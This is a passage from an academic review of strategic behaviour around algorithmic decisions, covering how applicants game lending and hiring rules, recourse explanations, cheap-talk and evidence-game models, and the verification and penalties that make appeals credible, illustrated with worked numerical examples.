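Secrecy can also harm the decision maker. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) compared a classifier's error when its rule is public with its error when applicants must learn the rule from past data, and called the difference the "price of opacity". *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) summarises the result as showing that small errors in applicants' estimates of the rule can lead to large errors in its decisions. Ghalme and colleagues take this as a reason for decision makers to be fully transparent.

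Suppose the lender from the earlier example, whose applicants qualify at 0.5 and can raise their scores by at most 0.2, keeps its bar of 0.7 secret, and applicants believe it is 0.68. Everyone with a true score between 0.48 and 0.68 raises their score to 0.68, and the lender refuses them all. It also refuses those between 0.68 and 0.7, who believe they already pass. Because applicants guessed 0.02 too low, the lender refuses every qualified applicant with a true score below 0.7, who make up 20% of all applicants. If they had guessed 0.72 instead, the lender would have wrongly refused only 2%.

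Many refused applicants would find it hard to appeal. An applicant with a true score of 0.6 deserves the loan, but her file shows 0.68, and she can't explain why she deserves it without admitting that she inflated her score.

Complete secrecy would work well in this example. If applicants knew nothing and reported their true scores, the lender could set its bar at 0.5 and decide every case correctly without burdening anyone. Problems arise when applicants have partial knowledge and the lender sets its bar to account for manipulation. Partial knowledge is probably typical, and it is spread unevenly. Harris and colleagues describe work by Bechavod and colleagues in which applicants learn about the rule from family and friends, so some groups are better informed than others.

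### Explanations as instructions

After a refusal, applicants can use an explanation instead of guessing. The most common kind for this purpose is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the applicant's features that would have led to approval. Huang and Grote give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher.

Suppose the bank tells Marta that it would have approved her with 260 euros more a month. She can look for extra work, report 2,660 euros on her next application without earning it, or appeal and say that the bank used an old payslip. The explanation helps her equally with all three, and it shows her how small a lie would be enough. Manipulation guided by a refusal or its explanation is called post-hoc gaming.

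*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods for choosing the advice. Let x be the applicant's present features, c the cost of a change and t the chance of success the advice should give her.

- A *counterfactual explanation* is the profile x′ with the lowest cost c(x, x′) among those that the model accepts.
- *Causal recourse* is the cheapest action after which the model will accept her with probability at least t. It takes account of how changing one feature affects others.
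- *Improvement-focused causal recourse* is the cheapest action after which she will be qualified with probability at least t.

A counterfactual explanation might show that Marta would be approved with 3,000 euros more in savings. Causal recourse would identify the action that raises her balance by that amount with the least effort, which might be getting the money from her brother. Only improvement-focused recourse requires her to become a better risk, so it would recommend paying off her store card if that made her likely enough to repay.

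König and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model has learned that suitable candidates often have a master's degree in software engineering, or are self-taught and active on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The company could advise a refused candidate to get the degree or to contribute regularly on GitHub. Studying for the degree teaches her to program, but GitHub activity is an effect of being a good programmer, and she can produce it with a tool that posts automatic contributions every day.

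### Advice that stops working

The first candidates to use such a tool may get interviews. If many others do the same, GitHub activity will no longer indicate skill, and the company's next model will give it little or no weight. Later candidates who follow the advice will fail. Self-taught programmers whose activity was genuine may fail too, because the model no longer uses the feature that set them apart. These programmers would have valid appeals, but would need to show their skill in some other way.

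König and colleagues call a method of giving advice *performatively valid* if its advice still works after people follow it and the model is retrained on the resulting data. The best possible retrained model must accept everyone whom the old model would accept after following the advice, however large a share of the new data comes from people who followed it. They prove that, if no hidden factor distorts the relations between the variables, advice can fail this test for only two reasons. Either it tells people to change effects of the quality that matters, such as GitHub activity, or the decision or the choice of advice depends on such effects, even if the advice tells people to change only causes.

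They illustrate the first problem with a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside. The staff estimate the risk of self-harm from a long-term score and a quick examination of the patient's mood that day. If refused patients learn to give better answers in the examination, their answers reveal less about their risk. A retrained model then relies more on the long-term score, and patients with an unfavourable score are refused again.

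Another of their examples shows a second, less obvious problem. Half the candidates have a degree. All of these are active on GitHub, and 55% are qualified. Of the candidates without a degree, 45% are qualified, and only that 45% is active on GitHub. The company accepts anyone whose profile gives at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It therefore refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and it advises them to get a degree.

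A degree does help these candidates, but only about 18% become qualified by getting one, because they all lack autonomy, a hidden trait that also matters for the job. If they supply a fifth of the new training data, the share of qualified people among all degree holders in the data falls to about 43%. The retrained model then rejects every degree holder, including those who already had the degree. Improvement-focused recourse with a target of 50% would not have advised these candidates to get a degree, but it would have had no other advice for them.

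König and colleagues also identify conditions under which advice about causes stays valid. One is that hidden influences change between applications, as a patient's mood may change with the weather. Another covers many common models in which hidden influences simply add to the visible ones.

Their simulations covered five artificial settings and one built on college admissions data. In each, effects were easier to change than causes, and a third of the data used to retrain each model came from people who had followed the advice. After retraining, acceptance rates fell sharply for applicants who followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse, by nearly 80% in the college setting. Rates under improvement-focused recourse did not change in any setting. Because the applicants' responses were also simulated, the results show how much damage easy manipulation could do, but not how many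 people would manipulate.

A bank again faces the practical difficulty of knowing which features are causes, and König and colleagues acknowledge that full causal knowledge is rare. A bank that gets the causes wrong may, in good faith, tell applicants how to game its decisions.

### Advice meant to persuade

A lender might keep its rule secret and still tell applicants what to do. Harris and colleagues study this using Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory about how someone with more information can influence others by choosing what to reveal. The lender commits in advance to a policy for giving advice, and applicants know the policy but not the lending rule. They follow a recommendation only if doing so seems worthwhile given what they can infer from it about the rule.

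In the main example, the lender wants an applicant to pay off debt. Paying gets her the loan only if her credit score is neither too low for it to help nor so high that she would get the loan anyway. Suppose the chance of this is 30%, paying costs her 1, and getting the loan instead of a refusal is worth 2. Without advice, her expected benefit from paying is only 0.6, less than the cost, so she does nothing. If she knew the rule, she would pay only when it made the difference, 30% of the time.

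The lender can do better by recommending payment whenever it makes the difference and also in 43% of the cases where it doesn't. It then recommends payment 60% of the time. An applicant who receives the recommendation knows there is an even chance that paying will get her the loan. That is just enough to make paying worth the cost, so she pays. This doubles the rate of repayment compared with publishing the rule.

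Harris and colleagues say that neither side is worse off in expectation under the best policy. In this example, that is true for the applicant compared with getting no advice. If she knew the rule, she would be better off by 0.3 on average, because she would never pay when it makes no difference. Suppose that in half of the cases where paying makes no difference, her score is too low for approval even if she pays. The lender then refuses a quarter of the people who follow its advice. Those refused have reason to feel misled, but the recommendation is not evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

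Harris and colleagues tested advice designed to persuade applicants, using data from 9,282 American customers with home equity credit lines, four features and hypothetical actions to improve them. The advice never did worse for the lender than full disclosure or no disclosure, and its advantage grew when applicants knew less about the rule. However, the test simulated applicants' responses and assumed they weighed probabilities perfectly. The advice must also stay private, since applicants who compared recommendations might reconstruct the rule.

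All of these models leave out detection. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) includes it in a model where many lenders and applicants adapt to each other over time. Lenders can set a low, medium or high approval threshold. Qualified applicants can leave their features alone or put in effort to raise them further, while unqualified applicants can fake theirs with little effort or improve them with more. Strategies that do well spread through each population.

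When lenders neither detect faking nor offer recourse (advice on how to qualify), they tend to become strict, and applicants either bear a heavy burden to meet the standard or fake their qualifications. Better detection reduces that burden and can lead applicants to improve. Where detection is imperfect, recourse can also lead a large share of applicants to improve. But when strict lenders offer recourse, lenders and applicants can fall into a cycle. As lenders relax their standards, more applicants fake, so lenders become stricter again, and applicants then use the advice to improve.

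Couto and colleagues also find that faster retraining can lead to a state in which faking by unqualified applicants prevails. This seems to conflict with König and colleagues' GitHub example, where retraining removes the reward for gaming. But retraining means different things in the two papers. Lenders in Couto and colleagues' population model adapt only by changing the approval threshold, while the company in König and colleagues' example can learn to ignore a feature that has lost its predictive value. The population model shows which patterns are possible under its assumptions, but Couto and colleagues did not test it on the behaviour of real applicants.

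### What-if queries

An explanation that helps people game a rule can also help them correct a mistake. In a case from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debts are too high relative to her income, but the record is wrong. Suppose the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a debt-to-income ratio below 40%. She calculates that her ratio is 35% and realizes the record must be wrong. Another applicant, whose ratio really is 45%, can use the same statement to work out how much debt to hide.

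For errors of this kind, Huang and Grote suggest the simpler step of asking Aisha whether the bank's record about her is right. She would find the mistake without learning the bank's threshold. Cofone and Strandburg also think that showing people their own data will rarely help them game a rule and can make decisions more accurate. A dishonest applicant may still learn from her data which of her debts the bank has missed.

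An applicant can't tell from her own file how the model used it. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. To support such a complaint, he would want to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. If the employer chose a single explanation to give him, it might tell him only that he would have got an interview with a PhD, which could be true but wouldn't help him.

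Huang and Grote therefore propose that applicants should be able to ask the model a limited number of what-if questions. A case worker who knows the law and the model would help them choose the questions, because applicants may not realise which of their circumstances matter. The case worker would also learn from earlier cases which changes flip the decision, and this knowledge would be just as useful for coaching a dishonest applicant.

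Huang and Grote limit the number of queries to protect privacy. With enough answers, someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information, and the technical safeguards against this work only if queries are limited. They regret the limit, because more queries would give an applicant a better chance of finding grounds to contest a decision. They discuss gaming later, as a drawback of their proposal rather than a reason for the limit, and warn that privileged people can manipulate more readily, which may increase inequality. They do not specify a number of queries and leave open how severe a drawback would be tolerable.

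A limit on the number of questions an applicant can ask, if chosen to protect privacy, may do little to prevent gaming. Suppose Marta thinks the income she needs is between 2,400 and 3,400 euros. Each yes-or-no answer lets her halve the range, so five questions narrow it to about 31 euros and ten to about 1 euro. An honest applicant who has found a wrong figure in her file needs only one question to learn whether correcting it would change the decision. But someone looking for discrimination may need many. Huang and Grote point out that a model might refuse a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, even if changing only race or only gender would not have changed the decision. With five protected characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 31 combinations of changes to try, so a limit strict enough to stop Marta would also stop this search.

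The risk also depends on which feature an applicant asks about. Questions about race or age give little help to an applicant trying to game the system, because she can't easily change either. Knowing the exact income needed won't help her much to lie about hers if the bank gets the figure from her employer. The dangerous questions are about features the bank doesn't verify. A bank could therefore allow few questions about those features and many about the others, a distinction that Huang and Grote do not make.

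### When the decision maker chooses the explanation

A decision maker that restricts queries keeps control of what applicants learn. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this control makes explanations unreliable when the two sides have opposing interests. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to use an explanation against it would rather give her one she cannot contest.

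The bank would have many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues trained a common type of model on the public German credit data and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Suppose the bank has mistakenly attached someone else's court judgment to Marta's file. It could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her without the judgment, and she would spot the error at once. But it could also truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with 260 euros more a month, and she might never find out about the error.

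Other kinds of explanation leave the bank similar freedom. On a dataset about incomes, four standard methods gave markedly different accounts of which features mattered most for the same decision. An explanation can also depend on whom the method compares the applicant with. In an artificial example, comparing someone with her own group instead of the whole population shifted almost all the importance from one feature to another. The choice between equally good models can also affect which explanations work. Fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model of the German data worked for another that had made the same decision.

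These results show that a bank could pick convenient explanations without telling a detectable lie, but Bordt and colleagues did not investigate whether banks do so. The researchers expect this to be harder with simple models that people can read directly, though they know of no research on such models in adversarial settings. Courts have ruled on what a decision maker must disclose, but one that must explain its decisions can still choose among true explanations.

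The same freedom could reduce gaming. From its 100 explanations, a bank could pick one that describes a real improvement the applicant could make and leave out those that describe an easy trick. An applicant would find it hard to tell whether the bank had chosen an explanation to prevent gaming, to hide a mistake, or both.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and query the model directly. She would need to query the model even to check that an explanation relates to it, and with that access she can test for discrimination and other faults herself. They acknowledge that how much she could establish this way is still an open question. An examiner would also ease the dilemma over what-if queries, because she has no loan to gain from learning where the boundary lies. She could tell Marta that the court judgment was the reason she was refused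 the loan, without telling her what income would have made up for it.

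## When an appeal tells the decision maker anything

Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of new evidence on appeal with the theorem, mentioned earlier, that more evidence never increases errors on average. A bank can always ignore extra evidence and decide as before, so making the best use of it can't lead to more errors on average. The theorem assumes that the bank knows the true probability of repayment, both given an applicant's original features alone and given further evidence such as Marta's contract.

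For the number of wrong decisions, this holds in general only at a threshold of 0.5, and Marta's bank lends above 0.80. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying, so the bank approves them all and 15 default. New evidence then shows that 50 are certain to repay and the other 50 have a 70% chance. The bank refuses the second group, although 35 of them would have repaid, and its errors rise from 15 to 35. But a threshold of 0.80 makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, and on that scale its losses fall from 60 to 35. This qualification matters little for appeals, because only refused applicants appeal. If the bank reverses a refusal only when new evidence raises the probability of repayment above 0.80, each reversal is more likely to remove an error than to create one.

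The assumption that the bank knows the true probabilities causes more trouble. To use Marta's contract correctly, the bank has to know how often people who submit such contracts repay. Suppose the bank used to see contracts only when customers happened to mention a new job, and 90% of those customers repaid. It now announces that a contract can reverse a refusal. Some people forge one, and others send a genuine contract without mentioning a new debt. If the repayment rate among people who send contracts falls to 60%, a bank that still relies on the 90% figure will approve people it should refuse.

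The theorem still holds here. A bank that knows the new figure is 60% can refuse these appeals and do no worse than if it had never asked for contracts. But then an honest applicant with a real contract gains nothing by appealing. Whether an appeals process helps such people depends on how many others falsely make the same claim.

### How many false appeals a process can bear

Suppose the bank has refused 1,000 people because their recorded incomes are too low. For 100 of them, the record is out of date, and the correct figure would have qualified them for the loan. All 100 appeal, saying that the bank has their income wrong. A share s of the other 900 make the same claim, knowing it to be false. If the bank can't tell the true claims from the false ones, the chance that any one appeal is valid is 100 / (100 + 900s).

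| Share of the 900 who lie | False appeals | Chance that an appeal is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 45 | 69% |
| 11.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 20% | 180 | 36% |
| 100% | 900 | 10% |

If the bank upholds appeals that are at least 50% likely to be valid, it can tolerate about 100 liars among the 900 people it refused correctly, or one in nine. If it wants to be 80% sure, it can tolerate only 25, which is less than 3%. If all 900 lie, an appeal has a 10% chance of being valid, the same as before the applicant wrote, so the bank learns nothing from the letter.

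Odds make the calculation easier to generalise. Before anyone appeals, the odds that a given refusal was a mistake are 1 to 9. An appeal multiplies those odds by a/s, where a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and s is the share of correctly refused people who lie in an appeal. Many wrongly refused people may not know that their record is wrong. If only half of them appeal, the highest value of s that meets the 50% standard is 5.6%, down from 11.1% when all of them do.

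A more accurate decision rule also makes appeals less credible. If the bank had wrongly refused only 20 of the 1,000, and 5% of the rest lied, an appeal would be valid 29% of the time instead of 69%. The bank would then turn down all the appeals, leaving the 20 people without a remedy because there were so few of them.

### Claims that cost nothing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. Marta's letter about her income is cheap talk if she doesn't mind lying and the bank never looks into it. If this is true of everyone and the bank upholds such letters even occasionally, all 900 correctly refused applicants gain by writing one. Only 10% of appeals are then valid, and the bank does better to reject them all. Adding boxes to the form for different reasons the record might be wrong doesn't help because, as Hart, Kremer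 and Perry (2015) point out in *Evidence Games*, when everyone wants the same outcome, everyone will use whichever message works best.

How far this argument reaches depends on how much the two sides' interests diverge. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject both the assumption of some economists that talk generally leads to efficient results and the assumption of others that it is never credible. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and wants a somewhat different decision. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. They also showed that, under further assumptions, communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem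 stands.

Suppose a council awards between 0 and 10 hours of home care a week, and every level of need is equally common. The council wants to award exactly what each person needs, but each person wants one hour more. If the council believed exact figures, everyone would add an hour. If it instead asks only whether the need is low or high, and awards 1.5 hours for low and 6.5 for high, people answer truthfully. Someone who needs 2 hours wants 3, which is closer to 1.5 than to 6.5, so she answers "low". Someone who needs 4 wants 5, and answers "high". The dividing line is at 3 hours, because a person there wants 4, which is equally far from both awards. The awards are also right on average, because the average need is 1.5 hours among people who need between 0 and 3, and 6.5 among those who need between 3 and 10. If everyone wanted 2.5 hours more than they needed, even this rough division would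 no longer work.

A council could therefore learn something from unsupported statements on an appeal form if the appeal were about how much help to give and the form asked for broad categories. A bank deciding whether to lend at all would learn less from such statements, because a refused applicant wants the loan whether or not she is a good risk.

Timing can still matter. In *Job Market Cheap Talk*, Weksler and Zik (2022) study a manager who tests job candidates. They find that a candidate's unsupported statement about her chances in the test can be credible if she makes it beforehand, and they recommend that recruiters give candidates an opportunity to do so. The statement affects both what the manager infers from the result and what he thinks of the candidate directly. If the same logic carries over to appeals, a bank that intends to contact Marta's employer should first ask her what the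 employer will say. But hiring differs from an appeal in many ways, and their model doesn't establish that asking first would work in an appeal.

### When lying has a price

Most people lose something by lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, mentions penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying figures, and experimental evidence that people dislike lying for its own sake. In his model, the sender's true quality is a number t between 0 and 1, and she wants the receiver to think it is higher. If she claims t′ instead of t, her payoff falls by kC(t′, t). The function C gives the relative size of the loss from different lies, and each further step away from the truth adds more to the loss than the last. The number k scales the loss from every lie.

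In the equilibria that Kartik examines, almost everyone exaggerates. The receiver knows this and discounts what she hears, even when it is true. Suppose the bank has learned that applicants overstate their incomes by 10%. It then treats a claim of 2,900 euros a month as about 2,636. If Marta really earns 2,900 and says so, the bank will refuse her again, because she needs 2,660 to pass.

The decision maker can still learn a lot from exaggerated claims. People with low true values (low t) exaggerate by different amounts, so she can work out each person's value. People with high true values bunch together on the highest claims because there is nothing higher to claim. When the deterrents to lying are very strong (large k), nearly everyone tells the truth, and when they are close to zero, most people bunch together on the highest claims and she learns little.

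This is a reason for an appeal form to ask for an exact figure and avoid a top answer such as "3,000 euros or more". Such an answer puts the applicants with the strongest cases in the same group as those who exaggerate most. The form should also require anyone who lies to tell as big a lie as possible, because ticking a box marked "my income is wrong" takes less nerve than inventing a monthly wage, an employer and a starting date.

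In the example with 1,000 refused applicants, s depends on how much people dislike lying. Suppose the amount they would give up to avoid making a false appeal varies evenly, from nothing to the full value of the loan. If the bank upholds every appeal, everyone without a valid appeal lies. If it upholds one appeal in nine at random, only the 11.1% who would give up less than a ninth of the loan's value lie, and half of all appeals are valid. The bank then approves about 11 people it should have approved originally and 11 it shouldn't have. The other 89 people with valid appeals get nothing, so a moderate dislike of lying isn't enough to make unsupported appeals useful. A deterrent that falls mainly on liars, such as a penalty for false claims, would do more.

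Effort can also discourage misrepresentation, if a weak candidate has to work harder than a strong one to write a persuasive letter. Language models can remove that difference. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated a model of a labour market and simulated what would happen if employers could no longer learn anything about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

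### Documents and who can forge them

Suppose the bank considers only appeals that come with a document, such as a letter from the applicant's employer. Of the 100 people with valid appeals, 80 can supply one. The 900 people without valid appeals would all like to send one too, but only some can forge a convincing letter. If 10% can, the bank receives 80 genuine letters and 90 forged ones, and 47% of the appeals with letters are valid. If 40% can, the bank receives 360 forgeries, and the share of valid appeals falls to 18%. Both shares are higher than the 10% for unsupported claims, but the share reaches 50% only if fewer than 9% of the 900 can forge a letter.

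The requirement also shuts out 20 people whose appeals are valid, so it isn't worth having if few people lie. Suppose the bank would otherwise uphold every appeal, and considers wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally bad. With 10% of liars able to forge the letter, requiring it reduces total errors only if more than about 2.5% of the 900 would lie.

Economists first studied the case in which people can withhold information but can't lie, in models that Kartik traces to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. For example, suppose four applicants have monthly incomes of 2,000, 2,400, 2,800 and 3,200 euros, all have payslips, and a lender sets credit limits by expected income. If none of them shows a payslip, the lender assumes the average, 2,600. The applicant with 3,200 therefore gains by showing hers. The average of the other three is then 2,400, so the one with 2,800 shows hers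 too. That leaves an average of 2,200, so the applicant with 2,400 does the same. The lender now knows that the remaining applicant earns 2,000. Economists call this process unravelling.

A lender can sometimes get applicants to disclose their income without forcing them, by asking for payslips on the appeal form and assuming the worst of people who send none. For this to work, the lender has to know that everyone has a payslip and can send it without any burden, and the payslips have to be genuine. Kartik's model connects this case to cheap talk. If the sender can also stay silent or make vague statements, and wants to look much better than she is, the result approaches full disclosure as the drawbacks of lying become very large, and no information at all as they disappear.

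Forged letters fall between these extremes, because some applicants can produce them and others can't. In 1986, Green and Laffont studied this kind of problem, which later work calls partial verification, for a decision maker that commits to a policy in advance. Which lies a person can tell depends on her true situation. The decision maker can then separate two people only if the one it wants to refuse can't pass for the one it wants to approve. A document is therefore no use to a bank, however impressive it is, if everyone the bank correctly refused could get it. Before choosing which document to ask for, the bank should find out which of those people could get it.

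It also matters whether small lies add up to large ones. Krishnaswamy and colleagues note that they do when people can only withhold facts, since someone who can leave out one fact and then another can leave out both. Any decision rule can then be replaced by one that gives everyone the same result and under which nobody gains by hiding anything.

This can fail when people can misreport only slightly. In the earlier loan example, where no applicant could raise her score by more than 0.2, the bar of 0.7 sorted everyone correctly only because some qualified applicants inflated their scores. No rule under which everyone was willing to report honestly would have sorted them as well. A document that an applicant either has or doesn't have, such as confirmation that she works for a certain firm, avoids this problem better than a figure she can adjust.

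### True but selective evidence

An applicant can submit only her favourable documents without lying. Her appeal can be valid, in the sense that everything she claims is true, and the bank may still be wrong to grant it. Hart and colleagues study such cases, which they call evidence games. An agent holds some genuine evidence, shows all or part of it, and wants the highest possible reward. The principal, who sets the reward, wants it to match what the agent deserves.

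In their example, which builds on a 1985 model by Dye, a professor negotiates his salary with a dean who wants to pay him what he is worth. There are four kinds of professor:

| Evidence the professor has | Share of professors | True value | What he shows | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news only | 20% | 102 | Good news | 90 |
| Good and bad news | 5% | 42 | Good news | 90 |
| None | 50% | 60 | Nothing | 50 |
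| Bad news only | 25% | 30 | Nothing | 50 |

Good news might be the acceptance of a recent paper, and bad news the rejection of another. The dean can't tell whether a professor with an acceptance letter is also hiding a rejection, so he pays everyone who shows good news the average value of that group, which is 90. That is correct on average, but it underpays a professor with nothing to hide by 12 and overpays one with a hidden rejection by 48. Similarly, Marta's contract helps her less if other applicants with similar contracts are hiding debts.

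A decision maker can limit this by asking for a complete set of records, in which a gap would show. If the bank asks for three months of statements from the account that receives Marta's wages, she can't leave out a bad week without the bank noticing. If it invites her to send "any documents that support your appeal", it can't tell what she left out. Even complete statements won't reveal an account that the bank doesn't know about.

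Krishnaswamy and colleagues design decision rules for applicants who withhold information. They call a rule truthful if nobody can do better by withholding a feature, and they prove that every truthful rule consists of one or more tests. Each test uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them. An applicant succeeds if she passes at least one test. An appeal form could likewise let each applicant submit either two payslips and a letter from her employer, or a tax return and six months of bank statements.

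Another of their methods resembles a points system in which each item can only add points. Under an ordinary system, a bank might deduct points when an applicant reveals a large debt, which gives her a reason to hide it. The truthful version instead gives her points for showing that her debts are small. If she says nothing about her debts, she gets no points for them, so she gains nothing by hiding one.

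The experiments tested these methods on credit data from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan, using samples in which half the applicants deserved approval. A fifth of the values were removed at random, so that some information was missing for reasons other than strategy. One conventional method trains a separate model for each combination of available features. On the Australian data, with four features, it was right 80.8% of the time when applicants reported everything, but only 54.5% of the time when they withheld whatever hurt them, which is little better than guessing. A set of tests designed together was right 79.2% of the time in both conditions. It therefore gives up a little accuracy with honest applicants for much better accuracy with strategic ones, if the latter behave as the experiment assumes. The experiment simulated the withholding and had every applicant make the best possible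 choice, so the conventional method's fall in accuracy is closer to a worst case than to a prediction.

Another conventional method, which fills each gap with a typical value, fell only from 79.6% to 79.1% on the same data. Krishnaswamy and colleagues explain that the typical values happened to count against the applicant, so applicants had little reason to hide anything. On the German data the same method fell from 66.3% to 58.0%. A bank that fills gaps this way should therefore check whether the value it assumes for a missing document is more favorable than the true value for the people most likely to withhold it.

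### Reading silence as bad news

In the example of the dean, professors who show no evidence are paid 50, their average value. Those who have no evidence are worth 60, those hiding bad news are worth 30, and there are twice as many with no evidence as hiding bad news. If the dean promised in advance to treat silence as neutral and pay 60 for it, the professors with no evidence would be paid what they are worth, but those hiding bad news would be overpaid by 30 instead of 20. The dean's loss on the two groups, which Hart and colleagues measure by squared error, would rise by half.

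The dean can't persuade professors with bad news to reveal it either. They would do so only if he paid at least as much for bad news as for silence, although they are worth less than people who have nothing to show. The best he can do is pay both the same, which is what happens anyway. This illustrates the main result of *Evidence Games*, that the decision maker gets the same outcome whether he commits to a policy in advance or responds to the evidence he sees. The proof assumes that people slightly prefer to reveal the whole truth when hiding part of it brings no advantage. Without this assumption, there can also be an equilibrium in which nobody shows any evidence, because the dean would suspect anyone with an acceptance letter of hiding a rejection. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome in nearly all such games by instead ruling out equilibria in which a group of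 people could gain by jointly changing what they disclose.

Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences from a defendant's silence, which American law forbids. In their model, a ban on such inferences can't make decisions more accurate. A ban could still be justified, because the principal's payoff ignores how errors are distributed among people. In the example, half of all professors lose 10 each because another quarter are hiding something.

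The same thing happens on appeal. Suppose all 900 correctly refused applicants appeal and 10% of them can forge the employer's letter. That leaves 830 appeals without a letter, of which 20 are valid. A missing letter lowers the chance that an appeal is valid from 10% to 2.4%, so the bank is right to treat it as evidence against an appeal, even though it misjudges the 20 people whose appeals are valid.

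Those 20 are unlikely to be a random selection. Suppose half of the 1,000 refused applicants have salaried jobs and half work for cash, with 50 valid appeals in each group. If 47 of the salaried workers can get a letter from their employer but only 33 of the cash workers can, 17 of the 20 people who lose out work for cash. The inference is still statistically sound in both groups, because an appeal without a letter is valid only 0.7% of the time for salaried workers and 4% for cash workers. But about a third of the cash workers with valid appeals lose out under the rule, compared with 6% of the salaried workers.

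An exemption for cash workers works only if the bank already knows who they are. If applicants can claim it just by saying they work for cash, everyone without a letter will say so, and the claim won't help the bank tell them apart. Even if the bank does know, the exemption puts it back where it started with that group, with 50 valid appeals among 500. It would do better to accept another document that cash workers have and people with false claims can't easily get, such as records of regular deposits.

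A bank can fairly refuse an appeal because a document is missing if nearly everyone with a valid appeal has the document, can get it with little effort or expense, and knows that the bank wants it. The last condition is the easiest to meet, because the bank can name the document on the form. If the form only invites applicants to explain why the decision was wrong, an applicant may leave out a payslip simply because they didn't think to send one.

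Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, and compare these people to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They think some of this harm is unavoidable, because if the decision maker accepted people who gave no information, everyone could get in by withholding everything. In their college admissions example, a college using the most accurate rule rejects every applicant who submits a high ACT score and no SAT score, although it would want to admit those who took only the ACT. An applicant who took only the ACT has a valid appeal, but no document to prove that she never sat the SAT. The organisation that runs the test could confirm it.

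## Checking claims, penalties and the cost of appealing

Marta's bank can ring her employer and ask whether the letter she sent is genuine. The call takes a case worker's time, so the bank will want to check as few appeals as it can. The number it must check to deter lying depends on how much an applicant loses if caught.

### When a false appeal stops paying

Suppose a successful appeal is worth G to an applicant, and filing one costs her c whatever the outcome. If her claim is false, the bank catches her with probability p, rejects the appeal and imposes a penalty F. Otherwise it believes her and reverses the refusal. On average, a false appeal brings her

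(1 − p)G − pF − c.

Lying doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ (G − c) / (G + F).

Let G = 1 and c = 0.05, so filing an appeal costs the applicant a twentieth of what the loan is worth to her. If there is no penalty for a failed appeal, the bank has to catch 95% of false appeals to deter them. If the penalty equals the loan's worth to her (F = 1), catching 47.5% is enough.

If filing is free and there is no penalty, the required rate is 100%. The worst outcome for a liar is then the refusal she already has, so she will appeal if there is any chance that the bank will believe her. A free appeal with no penalty therefore relies on people's dislike of lying, unless the bank checks every claim and never misses a false one.

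Checking a smaller share of appeals can leave the bank with more checks to make and more wrong approvals. Take the 1,000 refused applicants from the earlier example, of whom 100 have valid appeals, and let F = 1. If the bank checks 47.5% of appeals, nobody gains by lying, so it receives only the 100 valid appeals and makes about 48 checks. If it checks only 40% to save money, a false appeal is worth 0.15 on average to the applicant. The other 900 may then all lie, in which case the bank makes 400 checks and still wrongly approves 540 people.

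The bank also has to keep checking claims after applicants stop lying. Every check will then confirm a true claim, and a manager will be tempted to stop. If applicants expect the checks to stop, they will start lying again, so the bank needs to commit to a rate of checking.

Rejecting a false appeal is easier than proving that the applicant lied. Some statutes allow penalties for abusive complaints, but a penalty that requires proof of dishonesty applies to only some of the false appeals that are rejected. If the bank can prove dishonesty in a fifth of them and F = 1, it has to reject 79% of false appeals to deter lying, compared with 47.5% if every rejected false appeal is penalised. The condition also depends on people knowing these odds and responding to them, which tax authorities have tested in field trials of audits.

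### Procedures that check only some claims

Economists have long studied how to make decisions when checking is expensive. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers people whose resources vary by chance. No one else knows what they have unless someone pays to verify it. He uses this to explain why firms so often borrow through simple debt. A borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender looks into his finances only if he says he can't pay it. A council could treat its tenants the same way, accepting full rent without asking about income and checking everyone who asks for a reduction.

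Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study a decision maker with one thing to give away, such as a funding agency with a single grant. Every applicant wants the grant, and each knows how much good she would do with it. The agency can find this out only by paying for a check. Apart from the grant, no money changes hands, so the worst the agency can do to a liar is refuse her.

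Under the best procedure, the agency chooses a favoured applicant and a threshold in advance. It then subtracts the cost of checking each applicant from the value she claims. If every other applicant's figure is below the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the grant without a check. If any other applicant's figure is above it, the agency checks whoever has the highest figure of all, and she gets the grant if the check confirms her claim.

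Suppose the threshold is 6, a check costs 1 and Anna is the favoured applicant. If Ben claims 5 and Carla claims 4, Anna gets the grant unchecked, even if her project is worth only 3. If Ben claims 9 and Anna 7, the agency checks Ben. It checks any claim high enough for Ben to win, so he can't win by lying. Anna can win without a check only when the others' claims are low, which her own claim doesn't affect.

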